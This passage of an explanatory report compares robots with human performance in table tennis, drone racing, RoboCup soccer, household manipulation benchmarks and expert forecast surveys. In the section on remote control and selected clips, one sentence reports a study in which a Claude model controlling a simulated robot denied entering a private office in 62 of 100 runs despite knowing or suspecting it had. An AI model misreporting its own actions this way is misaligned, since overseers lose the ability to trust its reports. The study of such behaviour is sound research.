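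Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores of the next matches, which were all best of three games. Women and men have separate world rankings.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takako Nagao | 195 (women) | 17 February | 3 of 3 |
| Maki Shiomi | 32 (women) | 26 February | 3 of 4 |
| Daito Ono | 296 (men) | 4 March | 0 of 3 |
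| Maki Shiomi | 32 (women) | 18 March | 2 of 2 |
| Shunsuke Okano | 179 (men) | 18 March | 2 of 2 |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 25 March | 3 of 3 |
| Tonin Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 25 March | 1 of 3 |
| Fumiya Igarashi | 211 (men) | 25 March | 1 of 2 |
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 21 April | 2 of 2 |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches, including 13 of 14 against women and 4 of 10 against men. Kihara and Hirano were ranked 26th and 31st in the world when they lost, so the claim that Ace can beat leading professionals is sound. But Sony counts an opponent as beaten if Ace won at least one match. By that standard Ace beat seven of eight people, including Ryuzaki, who won two of his three matches. Ace had a winning record against only five of the eight. Mukai and colleagues report that Ace beat eight of nine professionals, probably because they counted Shiomi's two sessions as two players.

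The first five sessions had no external umpires. This probably didn't affect the results much, because Ace won 10 of 14 matches without them and 7 of 10 with them.

Sony says that the matches followed the official rules of the International Table Tennis Federation (ITTF), with some exceptions. For safety, the players did not change ends and could not cross to the robot's side. Ace served with one arm from a small cup that a machine refilled, which the team justifies by a rule that lets referees make exceptions for disabled players. Four games ended 11–10, although ITTF rules require a two-point lead, so the matches probably followed the Japanese league's rules, which Nature Asia says applied to the 2025 matches. These differences are small compared with the changes earlier robots needed, and Ace's opponents could hit the ball as hard and with as much spin as they liked.

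Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals in the women's team event, told Sony AI that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The estimate for men looks too high. A player ranked 50th would expect to win most matches against these four men, none of whom was in the top 100 at the time, and Ace won only four of ten. Ono, whose best ranking was the lowest of the eight, did not lose a game to it. Hirano's reason for ranking Ace lower among men is more convincing. She found that it made no mistakes in steady rallies, but expected that men with better serves or more power could break through its defence.

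### Whether top players could adapt to Ace

Mukai and colleagues think Ace could beat the world's top-ranked man with its current hardware if they collected more match data and refined its policy. They add that players at that level might adapt to Ace and still win. That possibility matters because all eight professionals were playing Ace for the first time, and few people play their best against an unfamiliar opponent.

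The scores are mixed evidence on whether players did better against Ace with practice. Ryuzaki lost his first match 11–3, 11–2 and then won the next two. Kihara lost all three of hers, but her average score rose from 2 points a game in the first match to 4 in the second and about 7 in the third. But Okano did worse in his second match than in his first, and Igarashi won his first and lost his second. Shiomi came back after three weeks and lost both matches, though Sony may have improved Ace in the meantime. The players had only two to four short matches each, which is not much time to find a weakness.

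Ace adapts mainly between matches. After each series of matches, engineers can add the new opponents' shots to the training data. Its policy has nine kinds of shot, which combine three directions with three types of spin. The software samples from them at random, which makes Ace less predictable but does not exploit an opponent's weak backhand. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says the work in the *Nature* paper concentrated on skill and left room for improvement in tactics and strategy.

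A useful next test would be to have one top player practise against Ace every week for a month while its software stayed unchanged. If Ace still won at the end, the doubt about adaptability would mostly disappear. Hirano's comments suggest that the robot might hold up better than expected. She said she partly relies on reading her opponents' emotions, pressing harder when they seem discouraged, and could not do that against Ace.

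Ace meets the earlier condition of playing without human control but not the condition of onboard sensing, and it is not a humanoid. Its wins over professionals show that software can predict and respond to a skilled opponent in real time when it has excellent measurements. They are much weaker evidence about a robot that has to track the ball with cameras on its own moving head.

### Humanoid table tennis players

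Humanoids play at a much lower level. In *HITTER*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fixed a racket to the wrist of a Unitree G1, the same general-purpose robot that the GMO team later raced in Beijing. The robot returned 24 of 26 balls that people threw to it and kept up a rally of 106 shots with a human partner.

The 106-shot rally is consistent with the robot's 92 percent return rate in the throwing test only if the rally was easier than the test or was the best of many attempts. The robot hit about 53 of the shots. With a 92 percent chance of returning each ball, it would return 53 in a row less than 2 percent of the time. A long rally also suggests cooperation, because opponents trying to win end most points within a few shots.

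HITTER depended on its laboratory even more than Ace does. Nine motion-capture cameras tracked both the robot and the ball, which the team covered in reflective tape. The software ignored spin and assumed that the robot would always hit the ball at the end of the table, so the human partner had to avoid short balls. The robot could not serve. But unlike an arm on rails, it had to keep its balance while stepping and swinging, and it returned some smashes 0.42 seconds after the person hit them.

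By October 2026 a G1 could win whole games of table tennis. *From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. If the games were played in that order, the narrowing scores might mean the player was adapting, but three games are too few to tell. The robot still relied on external tracking of the ball and its opponent's position, and its model of the ball still left out spin.

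The study of tactics is the more interesting part of this work. The team first trained a policy that could land the ball near a chosen target, then froze that policy and trained a second one to choose among nine target areas. Two simulated robots with identical strokes could then play each other using different tactics. The robot using the learned tactics won 89 percent of points against one that always aimed for the centre and 73 percent against one that always aimed as far from its opponent as possible. Where to hit the ball can therefore matter a great deal even when both players have the same strokes. Ace could presumably benefit from a similar policy.

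Dong and colleagues credit one humanoid system, SMASH, with playing from onboard vision. Tennis is further behind. In the main experiments in *Towards Professional Tennis Styles for Humanoid Robots* (2026), 35 cameras tracked the robot and the ball in a hall of about 20 by 8 metres, slightly smaller than a singles court. The robot learned strokes from broadcast videos of Rafael Nadal, Roger Federer and Novak Djokovic, but outside the hall the team demonstrated only serving, which doesn't require reacting to anyone because the server chooses when to toss the ball. Demonstrations of robots playing tennis against people, such as the one Randolph saw in Beijing, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the cameras were.

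### Drone racing

Autonomous racing drones have beaten human champions while carrying all their sensors and computers on board. Human pilots steer by radio and wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, so people and software can fly nearly identical aircraft through the same gates. This makes the comparison unusually fair.

Swift, a drone that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described in *Nature* in 2023, raced against the champions Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper. It had one camera, a motion sensor and an onboard computer. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. If Swift and the champions had been equally good, Swift would have won at least 15 races about 21 percent of the time, so the result is stronger evidence that Swift is as good as champions than that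 it is better.

Swift's races tested speed more than play against an opponent. Its software did not detect the other drone and always tried to finish as quickly as possible. A human pilot with a comfortable lead could slow down and fly safely, while Swift took the same risks whether ahead or behind. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the other drone, four from collisions with a gate, and two from flying slower. Swift was also given the gate positions in advance, and its developers had tuned its policy with data from test flights. The human pilots had a week to practise on the course.

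Peter Stone of Sony AI calls Ace the first demonstration of expert-level competitive play in the real world in any sport. Swift arguably achieved this in drone racing three years earlier. One objection is that drone pilots sit still while they compete, so Swift had to match their judgment and reflexes but not their physical movement.

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. It used a single forward-facing camera, did all its computing on board and reached almost 96 kilometres per hour. The result was stronger evidence than Swift's races in one respect, because outside organisers designed the course and other teams entered drones with the same hardware. At the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat the leading autonomous drone. Human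 and autonomous pilots therefore seem nearly equal, and a single crash can decide which side wins.

These drones have solved a harder sensing problem than Ace, but an easier problem in dealing with opponents. They process blurred images from a camera moving at 25 m/s, but the gates are fixed. To block or overtake a skilled rival, a drone would need to predict the rival's next move, as a table tennis player does.

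### RoboCup's goal for 2050

Soccer combines both problems and adds teammates and physical contact. RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, aims to have a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots beat the most recent World Cup winners under official FIFA rules by the middle of the century. Smithsonian Magazine reports that forty teams came to the first competition, in Nagoya in 1997, and traces the idea to a paper by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia.

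FIFA's rules don't restrict a robot's shape, so the word "humanoid" is essential to RoboCup's goal. Without it, a robot could be wide enough to block the whole goalmouth, or could score from anywhere by firing the ball from a cannon. RoboCup's humanoid competitions therefore require human-like proportions. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that they also allow only sensors with a counterpart in the human body. Cameras are allowed because they correspond to eyes, but magnetometers, which work like compasses, are not. The robots must play without human control.

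These rules forbid a ring of cameras around the playing area like the one Ace uses. A soccer robot has to find the ball through a camera on its head, which shakes with every step, while other robots block its view. RoboCup therefore requires more independence than the table tennis experiments do, and this has kept the level of play low.

ARTEMIS, a robot from the University of California, Los Angeles, won the adult-size competition in 2024 with 45 goals in six matches. It walked at up to 1.2 m/s, about a pedestrian's pace, and could kick without stopping. In a separate test without opponents, it scored on 42 of 50 shots. Its foot moved at about 3.2 m/s during a kick, while a skilled adult's foot reaches about 20 m/s in a hard shot.

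ARTEMIS's vision system shows how much the game had to be simplified. On a set of difficult test images, it found 90 percent of the balls but only 37 percent of the other robots, so the team added a separate system that used depth measurements to avoid collisions. The software also ignored anything that looked like a ball more than 30 centimetres above the ground, because it assumed the real ball would be rolling. This removed many false detections, but the robot would also have missed a high cross. ARTEMIS could not get up by itself after a fall, which the team left for future work.

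### The 2026 league and eleven-a-side matches

In 2026 RoboCup merged two of its leagues into a new Humanoid Soccer League, with divisions based on the robots' size and weight. One of the old leagues had used the Nao, a small robot that every team had to buy. B-Human, a team from Bremen, switched to the Booster K1, which is about twice as tall. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's robots now walk faster, at up to 2 m/s, and that the team used reinforcement learning in simulation to train them to walk, kick and stand up after a fall.

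B-Human won every soccer event it entered that year. At the World Humanoid Robot Games, it scored 79 goals and conceded five in four five-a-side matches. Scores like 21–1 and 24–0 suggest that B-Human was strong and that the other teams were still weak. Many teams had used their new robots for less than six months.

At RoboCup 2026, B-Human and HTWK Robots also played the first eleven-a-side match between humanoids. Having more players made it harder to decide who should stand where. The software assigns positions so that the longest walk to a new position is as short as possible, then the second longest, and so on. Ten outfield players can be assigned in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and checking all of them took about 150 milliseconds, which is too long because the software updates every 17 milliseconds.

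The team used a mathematical trick from simulated soccer. It sorts all the distances between players and positions and, in effect, replaces the *k*-th shortest with 2ᵏ. Each of these numbers is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, because

2¹ + 2² + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 2 < 2ᵏ

The assignment with the smallest total therefore also keeps the longest walk as short as possible. A standard algorithm can find that assignment about 7,000 times faster than checking every possibility. Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle to coordinating eleven robots.

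The robots depend on radio to coordinate. Each team may send up to 12,000 wireless messages in a match, which the robots use to share their positions, their view of the ball and their votes on tactics. The laws of human soccer forbid players from communicating electronically with each other. To meet RoboCup's goal literally, the robots would have to play without these messages and work out their teammates' intentions by watching or listening.

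### How far robot soccer is from the World Cup

RoboCup's humanoids play soccer against one another. RoboCup's matches against people have mostly been friendly games between the champions of a wheeled-robot league and members of the organisation itself. These robots don't have to balance on legs, and their human opponents are not athletes. No humanoid soccer result is comparable to Ace's match against Hirano, or even to the G1's games against a recreational table tennis player.

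Robots and people also play under very different conditions. The robot figures come from B-Human's matches in 2026, and the human figures describe a typical professional match.

| | Humanoid robots | Professional players |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pitch | 308 m² | About 7,100 m² |
| Area per player, eleven a side | 14 m² | About 325 m² |
| Length of match | 20 to 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Top speed | 2 m/s | 9 to 10 m/s |
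| Balls in the air | Not yet tracked or played | Common |

A good team of ten-year-olds would probably beat any of these robot teams on a full-size pitch. The children could run more than twice as fast, and they could get past the defenders on almost every attack by lifting the ball over them. The result would be closer on the robots' small pitch, where there is less space to run into.

The main obstacle in soccer is combining speed with the other skills the game requires. The humanoid sprinters at the Beijing Games ran faster than any soccer player but had trouble stopping, even on an empty track. The best soccer robots at the same event moved at a jog. Nobody has yet built a humanoid that can run at even half of sprinting speed while tracking a bouncing ball, changing direction and preparing for collisions.

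Safety may take longer to solve than skill. Table tennis is a non-contact sport, yet Ace's early opponents wore helmets and pads, and its later ones still had to stay on their own side of the table. Soccer players tackle, collide and fall on each other. A 60-kilogram robot running at 9 m/s has about 2,400 joules of kinetic energy, roughly the same as a person of that weight at that speed, but its limbs are metal and its motors can keep pushing after contact. World Cup winners are unlikely to agree to a match until robots have played many games against amateurs without injuring anyone.

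Table tennis gives some reason for optimism about RoboCup's target date, which is still more than 20 years away. Robots lost to every advanced amateur they played in 2024 and beat some of the world's best women in 2026. But much of that progress came from external cameras and a purpose-built arm, both of which RoboCup forbids. Humanoid table tennis players are a better guide, and their best published result is three games against one recreational player. The goal would look closer if a humanoid team beat adult amateurs on a full-size pitch, using only its own sensors and no radio.

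## Tests of handling objects

Researchers call tasks like folding a shirt manipulation, and they test them separately from running and ball games because robots fail at them in different ways. A robot folding a shirt touches it almost the whole time, and every pull changes the shirt's shape. In table tennis, the racket touches the ball for about a thousandth of a second, and the robot can plan its next stroke while the ball is in the air.

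### Why handling needs its own tests

While a running robot repeats nearly the same stride on hard, flat ground, a robot that handles objects has to judge contact, often without a clear view of it. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a single image may not show whether an object between the fingers is securely held, slipping or still resting on the table.

Soft objects are harder for robots to handle than rigid ones. Six numbers specify a box's position and orientation, but describing a crumpled shirt takes many more, and part of the shirt is always hidden. Simulators also reproduce cloth less accurately than hard ground, so engineers can't rely as heavily on the simulated trial and error that works for running. Many instead train policies to imitate recordings of people doing the task by remote control.

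Objects vary far more than running tracks do. One load of laundry can include towels, socks and dress shirts, which each need different grips and folds. Song and colleagues explain that two-finger grippers are popular because they are easy to control and hold things reliably, but they can barely turn an object within their grasp. Hands with several fingers can do this, but the policy has to control many more joints.

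Household jobs are also long chains of steps. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 95 percent of the time finishes only about 60 percent of its attempts (0.95¹⁰). Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, add that small errors build up over thousands of movements and that training recordings usually show only successes, which give the policy no examples of recovering from mistakes. The robot's cameras may also not show which step it has reached, since a robot that has just picked up a radio sees almost the same thing as one about to put it back.

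Trying again after a failure often doesn't help. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a coffee-making robot that missed its grasp on a filter and retried with the same policy completed the step in 14 of 100 trials. With an added module that used the history of the failure, it completed the step in 94.

### Household tasks in simulation

Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge sets household tasks ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The simulated robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms with two-finger grippers. Its policy receives only images, depth measurements and joint readings from the robot's own sensors. For each task, the organisers supply 200 recordings of people controlling the robot and test the policy with the objects in new positions.

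The main measure is the Q-score, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the fraction of a task's goals that the robot achieves. A robot that puts three of four toys in a box scores 0.75 but does not count as having completed the task. One system averaged 0.508 on sorting vegetables but never completed the task in ten attempts.

The 2026 results in the table come from He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, whose team came second.

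| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Time limit, as a multiple of the human operators' average | 2 | 1.5 |
| Winner's Q-score | 0.260 | 0.683 |
| Tasks the winner fully completed | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Runner-up's Q-score | 0.251 | 0.615 |
| Tasks the runner-up fully completed | 11.4% | 41.2% |

Easier tasks do not explain the gain. On the 50 tasks from 2025, He and colleagues measured a Q-score of 0.588 and a completion rate of 38.1 percent for their own system. That completion rate is about three times the previous winner's, and it was achieved under a tighter time limit. The 2026 winner, The North Star, has the same name as the team that came fourth in 2025 with a completion rate of 7.6 percent.

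The time limit applies to simulated time, and the simulation can pause while the policy decides what to do. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules, published in October, allow an average of one second of computing per simulated step. Each simulated second has 30 steps, so a system can run 30 times slower than real life and still qualify. The longest task allows almost 11 hours of computing for about 22 minutes of activity. This delay doesn't matter much when handling books on a shelf, but it would matter with a pan that is boiling over.

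The slowest systems use general language models. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 tasks that their trained policy did badly. Astra practised each task beforehand and then wrote short programs that moved the grippers to measured positions. Its average Q-score was 0.639, against 0.108 for the trained policy. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because the team chose some of the tasks after seeing Astra do better on them. An attempt took about 17 times longer than real time and cost tens of dollars. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a similar test with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, in which each model practises a task five times, keeps its notes and code, and is then tested on ten new scenes.

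Teams' own scores can be too optimistic. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that its system completed 45.4 percent of the public test cases, but an entry with the same method name completed only 32.0 percent of the organisers' hidden ones, though the two versions may have differed. Self-reported scores are not always inflated. He and colleagues measured 40.9 percent on the public cases, and the organisers measured 41.2 percent on the hidden ones.

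### Blind comparisons on real robots

Laboratories differ in lighting, tables and objects, so their success rates are hard to compare. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing policies in pairs. A central server picks two policies at random and hides their names. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs both policies from the same starting position. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and says which was better. Scenes and tasks can differ completely from one comparison to the next.

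To turn these preferences into a ranking, the team started from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If policy A's ability is 1.1 higher than policy B's, A wins about 75 percent of the time. The team extended the model to estimate how hard each kind of task is, because if two policies both fail at an impossible task, you can't tell which is better.

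Seven universities tested seven policies in 612 blind comparisons. The team also ran every policy on every task, which took 4,284 attempts. The blind comparisons produced a ranking closer to the one from this full run than conventional testing did. The results are hard to manipulate because nobody can choose tasks that favor a particular policy.

The design ranks policies without showing how often the best one succeeds. The standard robot is also a single arm with a two-finger gripper, which makes it poorly suited to testing how well policies handle laundry.

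The leaders have changed quickly. In June 2026 the Chinese company Spirit AI said its model had taken first place on RoboArena (Feng, 2026, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*). By November general language models held the top two places in a separate index of robot benchmarks, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground. The odds of the top system beating π0, an older robot model from Physical Intelligence, had reached 104 to 1. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Despite the top system's large lead over π0, more than half of the tasks still fall short of that 80 percent level.

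新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a test of four leading general models in simulation. They beat specialist robot models at following instructions and judging space, but all four did worse than a specialist called Paimon at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles.

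### The hand challenge and the work contests

The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games included 21 work events alongside the races. In the restaurant contest, a robot gripped a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turned the timer dial, according to *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *真高手不打低端局* (2026) reports that robots had 20 minutes to complete the steps in a set order, and that a failed step scored nothing. In the office contest, several teams that had entered as autonomous failed outright.

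The dexterous hand challenge tested shorter skills in eight separate tasks: assembling parts with a power tool, weighing powder, building with blocks, fastening nails, opening bottles, unpacking boxes, moving beans with tweezers and connecting cables. Teams could use remote control, but the organisers halved scores earned that way, according to 北京日报's *八大难题考验机器人指尖功夫* (2026).

北京日报's *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026) reports that fully autonomous teams won the power tool, powder, block and tweezer events. These wins are hard to interpret because of the factor of 0.5 applied to remote-controlled robots. A student operating a robot remotely moved 71 beans and came third. If the organisers halved her count directly, an autonomous robot needed only 36 beans to beat her. Autonomous robots could therefore have won even if they were only about half as fast as remote-controlled ones.

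Because of the same factor, the remote-controlled teams that won the other four events (nail, bottle, unpacking and cable) must have scored more than twice as much as any autonomous team that took part. Human judgment apparently helps much more in these tasks than it did in the half-marathon, where Honor's remote-controlled robot was only slightly faster than its autonomous one.

Results improved rapidly during the event, which suggests that the scores were far from a limit. The student had moved only 33 beans in the preliminary round a week earlier. The winners of the power tool event did poorly in their preliminary round because they had not prepared for the hall's lighting. After more training, their robot could work with the main lights off, align the screwdriver to within 0.1 millimetres and use torque measurements to detect when a screw was tight.

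### How to read a success rate

Most laboratories test a real robot only 10 or 20 times per task, so luck has a large effect on the result. A confidence interval shows how large. Suppose a robot folds 18 shirts in 20 trials. The observed success rate *p* is 0.9 and the number of trials *n* is 20. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

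where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Substituting the numbers gives (0.9 + 0.096 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or about 70 to 97 percent. The robot might fail on one shirt in 30 or on almost one in three. The simpler textbook formula would give 77 to 103 percent, which is impossible at the upper end.

Even a perfect score in 20 trials leaves a robot's true success rate very uncertain, with an interval of 84 to 100 percent. More trials narrow the interval. The coffee robot's 94 successes in 100 trials give 88 to 97 percent.

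*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* tested its policy against a Physical Intelligence model called π0.5 on 12 real tabletop tasks, with 20 trials each. Across all the tasks, the new policy succeeded in 58 percent of trials and π0.5 in 27 percent. In sorting food waste, the new policy succeeded 16 times and π0.5 twice. The intervals for those success rates are 58 to 92 percent and 3 to 30 percent, so the improvement is almost certainly real. In fetching and returning medicine, the new policy succeeded four times and a version with one feature removed succeeded five times, a difference too small to show which version is better.

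BEHAVIOR's larger samples allow finer comparisons. Each leading team's hidden test consisted of 2,000 attempts, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points either way if the attempts are independent. The winner's seven-point lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be due to chance, but the runner-up's 1.6-point lead over the third-placed team could easily be.

A confidence interval covers only the conditions of the test. If all 20 trials used the same shirt, the interval doesn't show how well the robot would handle a jumper. The interval is also valid only if the team decided in advance how many trials to run and reported all of them.

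### Remote control and selected clips

A video of one successful fold doesn't show how many attempts the robot needed. A robot that succeeds 10 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

He and colleagues measured how much selecting the best runs can improve a result. Their system completed about 41 percent of the BEHAVIOR test cases in an ordinary run. When they took the best result for each case from all their past evaluations, the figure rose to 79.5 percent, which no single version of the system could match. The organisers banned such selection from official entries. He and colleagues labelled the higher figure as cherry-picked, but the makers of a promotional video can select results in the same way without saying so.

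Hidden remote control is misleading because the robot physically performs the task but a person supplies the judgment. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt. Viewers noticed an operator's hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's, and Musk said that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. The video was evidence that the robot's arms and hands were good enough to fold a shirt, but not that it could see where the sleeves were.

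In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a Unitree G1 guided by GPT Astra tidies a kitchen it has never been in, gathering coffee bags and throwing away old cartons. This is much closer to useful housework than a sprint is, but two demonstrations, even honest ones, cannot establish a failure rate. A convincing test would include the number of attempts, footage of the robot at normal speed and a record of every time a person stepped in.

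An observer, rather than the robot, should keep the record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models controlling a simulated robot in situations designed to provoke failures. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

### Laundry and LEGO

Robots have long been able to fold some laundry, but very slowly. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 out of 50 towels, taking about 25 minutes for each. The Wilson interval for its success rate is 93 to 100 percent. In 2022 a two-armed robot there folded crumpled garments in just under two minutes on average and succeeded 93 percent of the time.

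The range of garments has since widened. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described a policy that could fold 11 kinds of item, from socks to button-up shirts. It folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. During training, people had taken over by remote control to correct mistakes, and the policy learned from their corrections. A robot trained this way can still count as independent if nobody intervenes during the test.

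A shop worker who folds T-shirts all day is a demanding human baseline for speed. Such a worker needs perhaps 10 to 20 seconds per shirt, so the 2022 robot was roughly six to twelve times slower. Physical Intelligence allowed 500 seconds for a button-up shirt, its hardest garment, which would be far too slow for a shop. Robots may have become much faster since then, given how quickly other manipulation scores rose in late 2026. None of the three kinds of test described above compares robots with shop workers at folding, so they do not measure the remaining gap.

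Even a low failure rate matters in laundry, because a robot that folds 95 percent of garments correctly has only a 36 percent chance of folding a load of 20 without a mistake. Better training cannot fix failures caused by the robot's body, such as those caused by Physical Intelligence's gripper, which was too wide. A useful test would start with a heap of garments the robot had never seen, some of them inside out, and count every human intervention as a failure.

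LEGO assembly involves less variety but more precision. At the Games, an autonomous robot built a four-layer arch from blocks in a little over three minutes. Those blocks only had to rest on one another, whereas LEGO bricks have to line up with the studs below and need a firm push. A small error can jam the brick or break what the robot has already built. Laboratory arms with purpose-made tools have assembled LEGO models from bricks in known positions, but finding the right bricks in a pile and fitting them with a general-purpose hand is much harder. The power tool winners' 0.1-millimetre alignment and force control suggest that robots are precise enough, but their task involved a screw, and a LEGO model can need hundreds of correct placements in a row.

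### Is folding harder than outrunning people?

Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan told Scientific American that people wrongly think folding laundry is easier for a robot than beating a human in a half-marathon. Whether Ding is right depends on how well the robot has to fold. Folding was the easier problem if it is enough for a purpose-built machine to fold one kind of item. The Berkeley robot folded its 50 towels 11 years before Cassie jogged five kilometres outdoors, and industrial laundries have long used machines that fold sheets and towels faster than people can, once someone has fed them in.

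Ding's claim is much stronger for a general-purpose robot that has to fold mixed laundry as fast as a shop worker. Robots beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, while robots in published folding tests are several times slower than a shop worker. This comparison is slightly unfair to the folding robots, because the runners had a rehearsed course, bodies built for racing and only one task. Under equally generous conditions, a robot built to fold one type of T-shirt on one table might beat a shop worker fairly soon.

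Athletic results poorly predict how well robots handle objects. Durable, well-cooled motors would also help a robot that carries boxes all day, but a race does not test how a robot uses its fingers, handles cloth or recovers from a missed grasp. Most of these tasks do not require legs, and the BEHAVIOR robot does its housework on wheels. At the Games, a company that specialises in robot hands won seven of the eight hand titles, while robots that their makers had rebuilt for speed won the sprint and the 400 metres.

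The recent gains in handling also have a different cause from those in running. Running robots got faster through better motors, cooling and body design. Playground credits the latest rise in its index to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, general models that can control robots their makers did not design. The next generation of such models would therefore be a better guide to when a robot will fold the washing than the next 100-metre record.

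## Surveys of AI researchers on robot milestones

In 2016, AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop worker about six years before one could outrun the fastest people, but the running came first. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected those forecasts in a large survey, which she repeated in 2022 and 2023. All three surveys included the same three tasks that need a robot body: a 5-kilometre race, folding laundry and assembling LEGO. The ten-year period covered by the 2016 forecasts ended in mid-2026, so they can now be scored.

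### How the surveys worked

Grace's team sent three surveys to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the other two.

| Survey | People invited | Respondents | Response rate |
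|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% |

The respondents are experts on AI, but not necessarily on robots, since all six venues cover AI or machine learning in general. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace defends the sample by explaining that her team contacts every author it can reach, pays participants and keeps the invitation vague, so that people with strong opinions are not much more likely to answer. She still tells readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

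The team asked when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that a top lab could do it within a year if it wanted to. A forecast is therefore much easier to prove right than wrong, because a task may be feasible even if nobody has done it.

Half of the respondents got each question in a *fixed-probabilities* framing and gave the number of years until the task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half got a *fixed-years* framing and gave the probability that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both framings produce points on the same curve of probability over time, so the answers should agree, but they often don't.

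To combine the two groups, the team fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. This is a flexible S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. When the shape is 3, the probability that a task is feasible within *t* years is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ) · (1 + t/θ + (t/θ)²/2)

where θ is the scale. With θ = 3.74 years, the curve reaches 10 percent after 4.1 years, 50 percent after 10 and 90 percent after 19.9, which is very close to the median answers for the race in 2016. The team then averaged everyone's curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

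This pooled estimate can differ a lot from the median answer. Suppose three researchers give a task a 50 percent chance of being feasible within 8, 10 and 40 years. The median is 10 years, but if their curves all have the shape above, the average of the curves doesn't reach 50 percent until about 12.6 years, because the third researcher's curve has barely started to rise by then. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that replacing the gamma curve with a more flexible one changes the result little, while taking the median of the curves instead of their average changes it a lot. It reports very low confidence that the median is better.

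### What researchers expected in 2016

For the race item, respondents estimated when AI would "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets" with "a bipedal robot body". The laundry item required a robot to fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. For the LEGO item, a robot had to build any set from its pieces and instructions with hardware not specialised for the job.

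The table gives the median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and, in the last column, the pooled estimates from the 2017 paper.

| Task | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Probability within 10 years | Pooled years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km race | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30% | 11.8 |
| Laundry | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 55% | 5.6 |
| LEGO | 5 | 10 | 15 | 57.5% | 8.4 |

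Counted from mid-2016, the pooled estimates are early 2022 for laundry, late 2024 for LEGO and spring 2028 for the race.

Question framing mattered most for laundry. Respondents who gave years put a 90 percent chance on laundry within ten years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it at 55 percent. AI Impacts reports that the fixed-years framing consistently produces later forecasts. The race and laundry items fit that pattern, but LEGO does not at the ten-year mark, where the fixed-years group was slightly more optimistic.

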